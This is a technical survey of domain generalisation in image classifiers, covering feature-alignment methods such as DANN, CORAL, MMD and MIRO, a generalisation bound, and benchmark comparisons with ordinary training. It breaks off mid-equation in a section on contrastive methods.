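# Domain generalisation and the choice between constraining a network's features and its final layer

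## What domain generalisation asks, and the parts of a network a method can change

Domain generalisation is the task of training a classifier on labelled data from several environments, called domains, so that it stays accurate in a domain that supplied none of the training data. A domain might be a hospital, a camera location or a style of drawing. The task arises when people collect data in a few places but want to use the classifier in many more, as is common in medicine and wildlife monitoring.

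Tumour detection illustrates the difficulty. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, includes about 450,000 small image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch is labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing scores 50%. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on patches from three of the hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of further patches from those hospitals, but only 84.9% from a fourth and 70.3% from a fifth, whose patches look the least like the others.

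Koh and colleagues tested whether the fifth hospital's patches are simply harder to classify by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a network of the same design can learn to classify those patches much better, and the change of hospital explains much of the fall. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the original experiment and found a similar fall, from 96.6% on the training hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% on the two unseen ones.

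How far accuracy falls depends a lot on which hospitals are used for training and testing. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports the accuracy of models trained on data from one hospital and tested on data from the other four. One model averaged about 95% across those four, while another averaged about 74%, with a low of 59% at one site.

Large pretrained networks have not solved the problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten networks pretrained on tissue images for general reuse, and found that all ten strongly encode which medical centre an image came from. When a classifier built on these networks mistook one cancer type for another, it tended to confuse the image with others from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20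 such networks and found that accuracy still dropped between centres after they corrected both the images' colours and the networks' features. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised an index of cross-centre robustness for every network it covered, with scores levelling off near 0.9.

### The problem in symbols

The standard formal definition of a domain $e$ is a joint distribution $p_e(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. In their survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) add that the training domains differ from one another and that the test domain differs from all of them.

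A deep classifier has the form $f_w(h_\theta(x))$. The feature extractor $h_\theta$ is every layer before the last, and it turns an image into a vector of features (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a common choice in this literature). The final layer $f_w$ is linear. It multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $w$ to give one score per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The average loss in domain $e$ is

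$$R_e(\theta, w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_e}\big[\ell(f_w(h_\theta(x)), y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The aim is to make this loss small in an unseen domain using data from the $K$ training domains only.

Nobody can guarantee that without further assumptions. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show why with a toy case. The sine function and a certain polynomial of degree nine are almost identical between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but they separate fast outside that range. A small network given $x$ as input had 0.3% error inside the range and 156% outside it. When given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead, the same network also had 0.3% error inside the range, and it stayed that accurate outside. They also prove that if noise is large compared with the difference between two candidate functions,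 no test on the training data, including cross-validation, can reliably tell them apart.

Training on several domains gives evidence that a single training distribution does not, because a pattern that holds in one hospital and fails in another is a poor candidate for use in a third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that this still requires assuming something stays constant across the training and test domains, and that methods are based on different assumptions about what that is.

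Two related problems, domain adaptation and test-time adaptation, allow the use of data from the test domain. In domain adaptation, the training algorithm gets this data, usually without labels. In test-time adaptation, the model is trained without it and then adjusts to unlabelled inputs from the new domain as they arrive. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) proposes a classifier, DARE, that rescales features by their covariance. The basic version estimates the new domain's covariance from the training domains alone. A variant computes it from unlabelled test inputs just before predicting, so only the basic version counts as domain generalisation. The two versions' scores should not be ranked together, since even a little test-domain data can improve results a lot; on the tumour patches, a single labelled slide added about twelve points.

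### How domains differ

A joint distribution can change in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

**The inputs change.** Here $p_e(x)$ changes while $p_e(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift. If a laboratory stains its slides a deeper purple, the images look different, but the stain doesn't change which tissue is tumour. Covariate shift seems to explain much of the gap between the five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which varying the stain colours during training closed the gap on a closely related dataset.

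**The label frequencies change.** One camera trap photographs mostly coyotes and another mostly bobcats, although each animal looks the same at both. If a blurry photo fits either animal equally well, the right probability for coyote is 50% where the two are equally common and 90% where nine animals in ten are coyotes. So a change in label frequencies also changes $p_e(y \mid x)$ for ambiguous inputs. In this idealised case, adding the right constant to each class's logit corrects for the change, but finding those constants is hard without data from the new camera.

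**The relation of label to input changes.** *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that built a model to predict which customers would stop buying. The training customers had all arrived before the firm's first "buy one, get two free" promotion. Receiving large discounts by email was associated with a higher chance of leaving among these customers, but a lower chance among those who arrived after the promotion. The model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random leaver above a random stayer) fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The reversal caused only part of this fall, because the mix of customers also changed.

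This last kind of change is usually called concept shift, though usage varies. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) also count the appearance of new classes as concept shift. Domain generalisation normally keeps the classes fixed.

Real domains mix all three. Camera traps differ in lighting, angle and vegetation, as well as in which animals appear. A change in relation can affect only some features. A spurious feature, such as the email discount in the retailer's data, predicts the label in the training domains but not reliably elsewhere.

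### Ordinary training and how researchers test it

The baseline for every method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the examples from all training domains, throws away the record of which domain each came from, and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(h_\theta(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

The computer takes a small batch of images, computes the logits and the loss, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Some papers, such as *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average the loss within each domain first and then across domains. This gives the same result as pooling all the images when the domains are of equal size; otherwise pooling gives larger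 domains more influence on the loss.

ERM's objective does not favour cell shape over stain colour if both predict the label in the training hospitals. This is the standard argument for replacing ERM, yet when the published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared fourteen algorithms under equal conditions, none beat ERM by more than one point on average.

Most comparisons use leave-one-domain-out testing. With four domains, a researcher trains on three and tests on the fourth, repeats this until each domain has been the test domain, and averages the four accuracies. DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for their comparison, automates this for seven image datasets. WILDS instead uses one fixed split for each dataset, so the test hospital in Camelyon17 is always the same.

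| Dataset | Images and labels | What differs between domains or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits, low (0–4) or high (5–9), with some labels deliberately wrong | How often colour agrees with the label: usually 80% and 90% in training, 10% in the test |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object, in photographs | Which of four older photo collections the image comes from |
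| OfficeHome | 65 everyday objects | Art, clip art, product picture, ordinary photo |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals in camera-trap photos | Four camera locations |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | Six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings |
| Camelyon17 | Lymph-node tissue, tumour or not | Five hospitals |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds | Whether the background (water or land) matches the bird |
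| CelebA | Celebrity faces, usually blond or not blond | Gender, which goes with hair colour in the training data |

Waterbirds and CelebA differ slightly from the other datasets. All their groups occur in training, some of them rarely, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Koh and colleagues call this setting subpopulation shift and treat it as a problem separate from domain generalisation. The debate about features and final layers draws on both problems, so both kinds of dataset matter here. Several of these datasets have flaws that limit what a score on them can prove.

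Colored MNIST also differs from the other DomainBed datasets because its designers deliberately reversed the correlation between colour and label in one domain. In the other datasets, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, changing the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right for a given image.

### Where a method measures its penalty, and which weights the penalty changes

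Most alternatives to ERM keep the classification loss and add an invariance constraint, often as a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} R_e(\theta, w) + \lambda\,\Omega .$$

Here $\Omega$ measures how much some quantity differs between the training domains, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\Omega$. CORAL, a method from 2016, computes $\Omega$ by comparing the means and covariances of the features across domains. Other methods compute it from the logits.

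It is tempting to sort methods by this alone, and to call a penalty on features a constraint on the extractor and a penalty on logits a constraint on the final layer. That goes wrong, because training sends the penalty's gradient back through the network to every weight that affects the measured quantity. Leaving out constant terms, the logits for one input are $s = w\,h$, with $h = h_\theta(x)$. By the chain rule, a penalty on $s$ has the gradients

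$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial s}\,h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial \theta} = \Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} w^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial s}.$$

The gradient on the right is generally not zero, so a penalty on logits also changes the feature extractor unless the researcher freezes it. A penalty on features, by contrast, has no gradient with respect to $w$, so it affects the final layer only through the classification loss, which refits that layer to the altered features.

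A small calculation shows how much freezing matters. Take a network with one logit and two features, cell shape and stain colour, each with weight 1. Average cell shape is the same in two hospitals, and average stain colour differs by 2. Let the penalty be the squared difference between the hospitals' average logits:

$$\Omega = (1 \times 0 + 1 \times 2)^2 = 4.$$

If we freeze the features and follow the gradient of the penalty alone, the weight on colour shrinks to 0 and the weight on shape stays at 1. The features still contain stain colour, but the logit no longer depends on it. If we instead fix the final layer and let the feature averages move, gradient descent lowers both differences by the same amount until shape differs by $-1$ and colour by $+1$. The penalty is zero again, but now both features differ between the hospitals, and the two differences cancel in the logit. Real training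 updates the features and final layer together and also minimises the classification loss, so invariant logits are compatible with very different features.

Freezing does occur in practice. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026), in *HypCBC*, keep a pretrained extractor fixed and train two small branches on top of it, one that compresses the features to 128 numbers and one that compresses them to two. Each branch produces its own logits. A penalty pulls the larger branch's class probabilities towards those of the smaller, on the grounds that two numbers leave little room for information about the domain. The penalty acts on logits and the extractor never moves. (Slightly more than the final layer does move, since the compressing layers are trainable too.)

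*Cross-Domain Generalization in Optical Networks via Joint Contrastive and Classification Learning* (2026) studies how to predict signal quality in fibre networks, and argues against freezing the features while the classifier is trained. It uses a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together. The paper reports that if the features are trained with this loss alone and then frozen, each class is often compact but not well separated from the others. It therefore trains the features with the contrastive and classification losses at the same time.

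Invariance can also end up in the layers between the features and the loss, rather than in the features themselves. In contrastive learning, researchers often attach a small network called a projector after the extractor, compute the loss on its output, and discard it after training. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) tried projectors of several sizes on coloured digits. With larger projectors, a separate classifier could identify the domain more accurately from the extractor's output. The paper speculates that the projector was removing the domain information in place of the extractor, so the invariance was lost when the projector was discarded. The result comes from one synthetic dataset, and the paper expresses doubt that it would carry over to real images.

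Defining the feature extractor as everything before the last layer is a convention and doesn't reflect a natural division in the network. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) took a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs and fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer. The further the new data lay from the pretraining data, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. Some of the problem may therefore arise late in the extractor, where neither "bad features" nor "bad final layer" describes it well.

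### Five positions

With measurement and movement kept apart, the main positions look like this.

| Position | Where the method measures its penalty | Which weights move | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain the features | On the features from each domain | The penalty moves the extractor; the classification loss moves both parts | CORAL |
| Require features that share one best classifier | On how far the best final layer differs between domains, given the features | Mainly the extractor, which has to supply such features | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) |
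| Change only the final layer | On the final layer's outputs, with frozen features | The final layer | DARE |
| Constrain the two together | On logits, or on features and logits at once, with nothing frozen | Both parts | A logit penalty in end-to-end training |
| Rely on ordinary training and weight averaging | Nowhere | All weights, through the classification loss; averaging then merges several versions of the network | ERM |

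IRM constrains the features, requiring that the same final layer be best for them in every training domain. It is the easiest method to misclassify because its condition mentions the final layer.

These positions reflect a disagreement about what fails when a network is applied to a new domain. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, either the network has learned the wrong features, or it has learned good ones but failed to find the linear classifier on top that generalises best. They wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations because it measures the features and classifier together. One diagnostic is a target-assisted refit, which freezes the features, refits the final layer with labelled data from the test domain, and measures the resulting accuracy. This indicates how well a classifier could perform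 with those features, but not whether anyone could find the same classifier without the test-domain labels.

Researchers also dispute whether removing differences between domains helps. If the difference is stain colour, a network loses little by discarding it. But *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* argues that requiring invariance across more domains leaves fewer features that qualify, and excludes some that are useful in some domains but not all.

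It is also unclear how much of this can be settled with the existing benchmarks. On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy at the test hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs that differ only in their random seed. Koh and colleagues averaged ten runs, but that still leaves a standard error of about two points, which is larger than many of the improvements reported in this field.

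## The case for constraining the feature extractor

A network's final layer stays fixed after training, so it makes errors at the same rate in any two domains where features and labels have the same joint distribution. Researchers who constrain the feature extractor try to make that distribution the same across domains. They train the extractor to leave out whatever distinguishes the training domains, fit one final layer to the resulting features, and expect that layer to work in new domains. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues argued in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) that a network should base its predictions on features that don't reveal which domain an input came from. For the tumour patches, the features would describe the cells and contain no information about the hospital.

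The features must match across domains, and a given feature vector must also correspond to the same label in each domain. The theory behind these methods accounts for the second requirement with a separate term.

### The Ben-David bound

The theory comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a source domain $S$ with labels and a target domain $T$ without them, and their example is a spam filter built from some users' email and then given to a new user. Let $\epsilon_S(f)$ and $\epsilon_T(f)$ be the error rates of a two-class classifier $f$ in the two domains. For every $f$ in a chosen set of classifiers $F$,

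$$\epsilon_T(f) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \epsilon_{\text{joint}} .$$

The first term is the source error, which ordinary training reduces.

The second term is half the divergence between the domains:

$$d(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{f,f'\in F}\Big|\Pr_S[f(x)\neq f'(x)] - \Pr_T[f(x)\neq f'(x)]\Big| .$$

To find it, take two classifiers from $F$, measure how often they disagree in each domain, and look for the pair whose disagreement rate changes most. Ben-David and colleagues chose this over more familiar distances because it ignores differences between the domains that no classifier in $F$ could be affected by, and because unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. (The full theorem adds a term for the error in that estimate, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

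The third term is the smallest joint error, which is the source error plus the target error of the single classifier $f^*$ that minimises their sum. If no classifier in $F$ does well in both domains, this term is large and the bound guarantees little.

The proof uses the fact that, in the target domain, $f$ can only be wrong where $f^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, their disagreement rate in the target is at most their rate in the source plus $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$. In the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 4%, a divergence of 0.12 and a joint error of 3%, the target error is at most $4 + 6 + 3 = 13\%$.

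This applies to a deep network if we treat the features as the inputs and let $F$ be the set of possible final layers. The divergence then depends on the extractor, so training can reduce it. The joint error also depends on the extractor, but it can't be measured without target labels. It rises if the extractor discards information that the target labels depend on. Several later proofs that alignment can be harmful start from this fact.

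### What must hold when the target is unseen

In domain generalisation, researchers have no inputs or labels from the target domain during training, so they can't measure the divergence between source and target features. For example, a researcher can check whether the features from three hospitals match, but needs a further assumption to conclude anything about a fourth.

Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, state one such assumption. They measure the balanced error rate (BER), which is the error rate within each class averaged over the classes, and prove that

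$$\text{BER}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\text{BER}_e + \kappa + \alpha\,\delta .$$

Both $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are upper limits on total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For examples of the same class, $\kappa$ limits the distance between the features of any two training domains. $\delta$ limits the distance between the raw inputs of the unseen domain and those of the nearest training domain. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, depends on how strongly the extractor separates different inputs.

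Alignment can lower $\kappa$, but no training method changes $\delta$. The theorem is therefore useful only if the new domain resembles at least one of the old ones, which is a demanding condition when domains are compared by raw pixels. Almost no photograph could be mistaken for a pencil sketch, for example. If a network is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on sketches, $\delta$ is probably close to 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing unless $\alpha$ is small.

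### Domain-adversarial training

One way to estimate the divergence is to train a second classifier to tell the domains apart: the lower its error, the further apart they are. Ganin and colleagues turned this into a training method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It attaches a domain classifier $g_\psi$ to the features, next to the final layer. If $L_D(\theta,\psi)$ is the domain classifier's average loss and $R(\theta,w)$ the usual classification loss, the objective is

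$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; R(\theta,w) - \lambda\,L_D(\theta,\psi).$$

For each batch, the computer passes the images through the extractor and sends the features both to the final layer and to the domain classifier. It then updates the three sets of weights with step size $\mu$:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \psi},\qquad w \leftarrow w - \mu\frac{\partial R}{\partial w},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \theta}\Big).$$

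The first update makes the domain classifier better at identifying domains. The last update contains the same loss with the opposite sign, so the extractor learns features that make the domains harder to identify. The classification loss keeps the extractor from discarding all information about the input.

Standard software only minimises, so Ganin and colleagues reverse the gradient's sign with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. This layer returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ on the backward pass. In the first version of the method, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplied by $-\lambda$, which scales the gradient that reaches the extractor without slowing the domain classifier's training.

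If training succeeds with three hospitals of equal size, the domain classifier can do no better than assign each hospital a probability of one third. This result is meaningful only if the domain classifier is flexible enough. Ganin and colleagues note that the theory requires it to be able to represent every function that the label classifier can. Otherwise, the features could contain a difference between domains that affects the labels but that the domain classifier misses.

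"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" illustrated DANN with two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and a copy rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network trained on the first set misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified both sets perfectly. But DANN had access to the rotated points during training, without their labels, so this was domain adaptation. For domain generalisation, researchers give the domain classifier the $K$ training domains instead, so the extractor learns to remove only the differences among those domains.

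### Matching means and covariances

It is also possible to skip the second classifier and compare summary statistics directly, which is easier to optimise. The first version of CORAL (correlation alignment) matched covariances by applying a linear transformation to features that a network had already produced. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the idea into a penalty on differences in covariance, which can train the network itself. For two domains $A$ and $B$ with $d$ features,

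$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_A - C_B\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the covariance matrices in the current batch and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose each patch has two features, cell shape and stain colour. Three patches from hospital $A$ have the features $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and three from hospital $B$ have $(-1,2)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,-2)$. All the averages are zero. Dividing the sums of products by $n-1=2$ gives

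$$C_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_A-C_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries sum to 27, and $4d^2=16$, so the penalty is $27/16\approx1.69$. Cell shape varies equally in both hospitals, so its variance adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty arises because the spread of stain colour differs between the hospitals and because stain colour and cell shape are related in opposite directions in the two hospitals.

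The extractor can bring this penalty to zero in several ways. It can drop stain colour, which leaves both hospitals with the same matrix. It can multiply hospital $B$'s stain values by $-\tfrac12$, which makes the two sets of features identical without dropping anything, but it must then identify which hospital a patch came from. It can also map every patch to the same point. Sun and Saenko point out this last solution, which is why they always train with the classification loss as well.

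The final layer can also undo part of the penalty's effect. If the extractor halves every feature, each covariance falls to a quarter and the penalty to a sixteenth, about 0.11. If the final layer's weights then double, every logit is unchanged, so the predictions depend on the hospital just as much as before. Penalising large weights limits this, but a small CORAL loss is still weak evidence that the predictions have become more stable.

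Sun and Saenko applied the loss to the output of the last layer, which in their experiment was 31 class scores, so Deep CORAL originally constrained logits. It used unlabelled images from the test domain and averaged 72.1% accuracy on a set of office objects, against 70.1% for the same network without the loss. The version in DomainBed compares features and adds a comparison of their means. Comparing the means matters because adding 10 to every stain value in hospital $B$ would leave $C_B$ unchanged. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) still uses the covariance loss on features, to align two sources of radiation measurements.

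Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a more general comparison. It requires a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. If $a$ and $a'$ are the features of random examples from one domain, and $b$ and $b'$ those of random examples from the other,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

MMD is small when examples are about as similar across the domains as within them. The kernel determines which differences between the domains it measures. If $k$ is the ordinary dot product, MMD compares only the means, and for the six patches above it is 0. If $k$ is the square of the dot product, it compares the average products of features, and the result is 12. This is why Sun and Saenko describe CORAL as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

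### Matching within each class

DANN, CORAL and MMD compare features across whole domains, which causes problems when label frequencies differ. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes and another mostly bobcats, identical feature distributions would force the final layer to predict the same share of coyotes for both cameras.

Class-conditional alignment instead compares coyotes with coyotes and bobcats with bobcats. In CDANN, the conditional form of DANN, the domain classifier receives the label along with the features. Shui and colleagues combine the two as an outer product, a grid with one row per class that contains the features in the true class's row and zeros elsewhere. Even a linear domain classifier then has separate weights for each class. The objective is the same as DANN's, except that $g_\psi(h_\theta(x)\otimes y)$ replaces $g_\psi(h_\theta(x))$. The method needs labels from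 every domain it aligns, which are available in domain generalisation but not in unsupervised domain adaptation. Shui and colleagues also prove that if the features match within each class and all classes are equally common, the overall feature distributions match too. Resampling the training data can make the classes equally common.

On PACS with ResNet-18, a small network, Shui and colleagues report 77.7% for ERM, 79.2% for DANN and 80.3% for CDANN. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same scores for DANN and CDANN but 79.8% for ERM, so most of the apparent gain could come from a weak baseline. The comparison is rough, since Shui and colleagues average accuracy over classes and use three layers where Chen and colleagues use one final layer.

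Feature alignment has another limit, unrelated to baselines, on Colored MNIST. When the test domain reversed the link between colour and label, Shui and colleagues measured accuracies of 26.8% for ERM, 26.7% for DANN and 27.1% for CDANN, all well below chance. Red and green are about equally common in each training domain, so aligning the overall feature distributions does not push the extractor to remove colour. Aligning them within classes provides only a faint signal, since a domain classifier that knew both colour and label would be right 55% of the time. IRM, which doesn't match feature distributions, reached 40.7%.

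### Smoothness and the Jacobian penalty

Shui and colleagues also object to relying on alignment alone because of a problem they call over-matching. Many different extractors align the training domains perfectly, and some are so irregular that a small change in the inputs breaks them.

Their example has a single input number, which runs from 0 to 2 in one domain and from 3 to 5 in the other. The extractor leaves the first domain as it is. In the second, it subtracts 2 from inputs up to 4 and replaces any larger input $x$ by $5-x$. Both classes then have the same features in both domains, and the classifier makes no training errors. But the extractor jumps at 4, where the feature drops from 2 to just under 1 and the prediction flips. If a new domain is a copy of the second moved up by 0.1, some inputs from the lower class cross 4 and the network misclassifies them. (The classes already meet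 at 4 in the training data, so any accurate classifier has to switch there. The example proves that alignment permits fragile extractors, but it doesn't prove that a smoother one would have done better.)

The factor $\alpha$ in their bound is meant to capture this fragility. It is the largest total variation distance between the feature distributions that the extractor produces for two different inputs. Shui and colleagues model the features as $h_\theta(x)$ plus Gaussian noise and show that $\alpha$ is then small if $h_\theta$ changes slowly. But an ordinary extractor adds no noise, so $\alpha$ equals 1 whenever any two inputs have different features, no matter how smooth the extractor is. The theorem is therefore a reason to try smoothness, but it gives no guarantee for ordinary networks.

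The penalty itself is easy to compute. The computer draws one image $x_e$ from each training domain and blends them with random weights $\gamma_e$ that sum to 1:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{e=1}^{K}\gamma_e x_e,\qquad \Omega_{\text{Jac}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial h_\theta(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}}\Big\rVert_F .$$

The Jacobian is a table of how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. Penalising its size makes the features less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, and applying the penalty to the blended images extends this to the space between the training domains.

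Adding this penalty raised CDANN's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.3% on PACS and from 56.3% to 59.1% on OfficeHome. It also raised the accuracy of ERM, which does not align features, from 77.7% to 79.7% on PACS and from 54.7% to 55.9% on OfficeHome. So smoothness seems to help by itself, and to help more when the features are also aligned. Too large a penalty lowered accuracy, as one would expect, since the smoothest possible extractor gives every image the same features.

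### Staying close to a pretrained network

Every method so far, except the Jacobian penalty, looks for stable features by comparing the training domains. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, doubt that a few domains contain enough information for this. They point to CORAL's scores on DomainNet, which are between 46.6% and 59.8% on four styles but only 19.7% on infographics and 13.4% on quick line drawings.

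Their method, MIRO, starts from an imaginary "oracle" extractor that works in every possible domain. The aim is to keep the classification loss low while the trained features $Z$ retain as much information as possible about the oracle's features $Z^*$. This quantity, the mutual information, has a lower bound:

$$I(Z^*;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Z^*\mid Z)\big] + H(Z^*),$$

where $q$ is any model that predicts the oracle's features from the trained ones, and $H(Z^*)$ doesn't depend on the network being trained. Since no oracle exists, Cha and colleagues substitute the features $Z^0$ of the pretrained network from which training starts. This loosens the bound by an amount that grows with the distance between the pretrained network and the oracle, so MIRO depends on pretraining having covered something like the unseen domain.

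With a Gaussian for $q$, and the simple design that worked as well as more elaborate ones, the loss becomes

$$R(\theta,w) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_j\Big[\log v_j + \frac{(z^0_j - z_j)^2}{v_j}\Big].$$

Here $z_j$ is a feature in the network being trained, $z^0_j$ is the same feature in a frozen copy of the pretrained network, and $v_j$ is a variance learned for each feature. If a feature's average squared change is $m_j$, its penalty is smallest when $v_j=m_j$, where it equals $\log m_j + 1$. The penalty therefore grows quickly for small changes and slowly for large ones. A feature that the task strongly requires to change can do so with little extra penalty, while the rest stay near their pretrained values. Cha and colleagues apply the penalty to the outputs of several blocks, including the last. The learned variances were larger in later blocks, so the network changed most near its output.

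MIRO's loss does not use domain labels. It constrains the features without matching domains, so its success or failure is not direct evidence about alignment.

### How the methods score

Cha and colleagues collected scores for ResNet-50, and Chen and colleagues later ran the same methods on the smaller ResNet-18. All scores are percentages, and the averages cover PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

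| Method | PACS, ResNet-50 | Average, ResNet-50 | PACS, ResNet-18 | Average, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2 | 64.2 | 79.8 | 58.1 |
| DANN | 83.6 | 62.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 |
| CDANN | 82.6 | 62.0 | 80.3 | 57.2 |
| MMD | 84.7 | 58.8 | 81.3 | 53.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 64.5 | 81.7 | 59.4 |
| MIRO | 85.4 | 65.9 | 75.9 | 58.8 |

Small gaps in the ResNet-50 columns deserve little weight, because Cha and colleagues took the alignment methods' scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and the ERM score from a different set of runs. Still, on both networks, both adversarial methods average below ERM and CORAL averages slightly above it. MMD's low average on ResNet-18 comes entirely from DomainNet, where it scored 7.9% against 35.3% for ERM. On the other four datasets it averages about 64.5%, against 63.8% for ERM. That looks more like failed training on one large dataset than a general weakness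 of the idea.

MIRO beat ERM on all five datasets, including PACS, in the ResNet-50 experiments by Cha and colleagues. In the ResNet-18 rerun it lost to ERM by 3.9 points on PACS but still beat it on average, partly because it gained 3.5 points on OfficeHome. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on PACS to the pretraining data. MIRO pulls the features towards those of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, and this can reduce accuracy when the test images are cartoons or sketches.

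Cha and colleagues had found something similar. Raising $\lambda$ made MIRO worse relative to ERM with ImageNet pretraining, most clearly on cartoons and sketches, but helped with networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of more varied images. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because ResNet-50 was also pretrained on ImageNet and gained 1.2 points on PACS. The size of the network or the choice of $\lambda$ may account for the rest, but neither paper separates these effects. Chen and colleagues were also proposing a competing method, which constrains the features and final layer together.

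MIRO's largest gains came with stronger pretraining. Starting from CLIP, a vision transformer pretrained on 400 million captioned images, ERM reached an average accuracy of 61.1% and MIRO 73.7%. ERM did worse from CLIP than from an ImageNet ResNet-50, so apparently ordinary training was damaging good features and much of MIRO's gain came from preventing that. Other techniques can also protect the features. With a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, MIRO raised average accuracy from 68.0% to 74.1%, while averaging the network's weights during ordinary training reached 73.2%.

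One of the simplest feature constraints also did well. Chen and colleagues penalised the squared distance between each image's features and a running average of the features for its class, again without domain labels, as a comparison for their own method. The penalty's average accuracy across PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet was 59.8%, against 58.6% for ERM.

### Contrastive methods

Some recent methods constrain the features during contrastive pretraining, before fitting a final layer. One is the 2026 fine-tuning method for pathology networks, which targets stain and scanner bias. Another, from *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, adjusts the contrastive loss according to how recognisable each image's domain is.

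In this kind of training, the computer makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and blurring. The loss pulls the two versions' features together and pushes them away from those of the other images in the batch, called negatives. For image $i$,

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau_0)}{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau_0)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau_{ij})},$$
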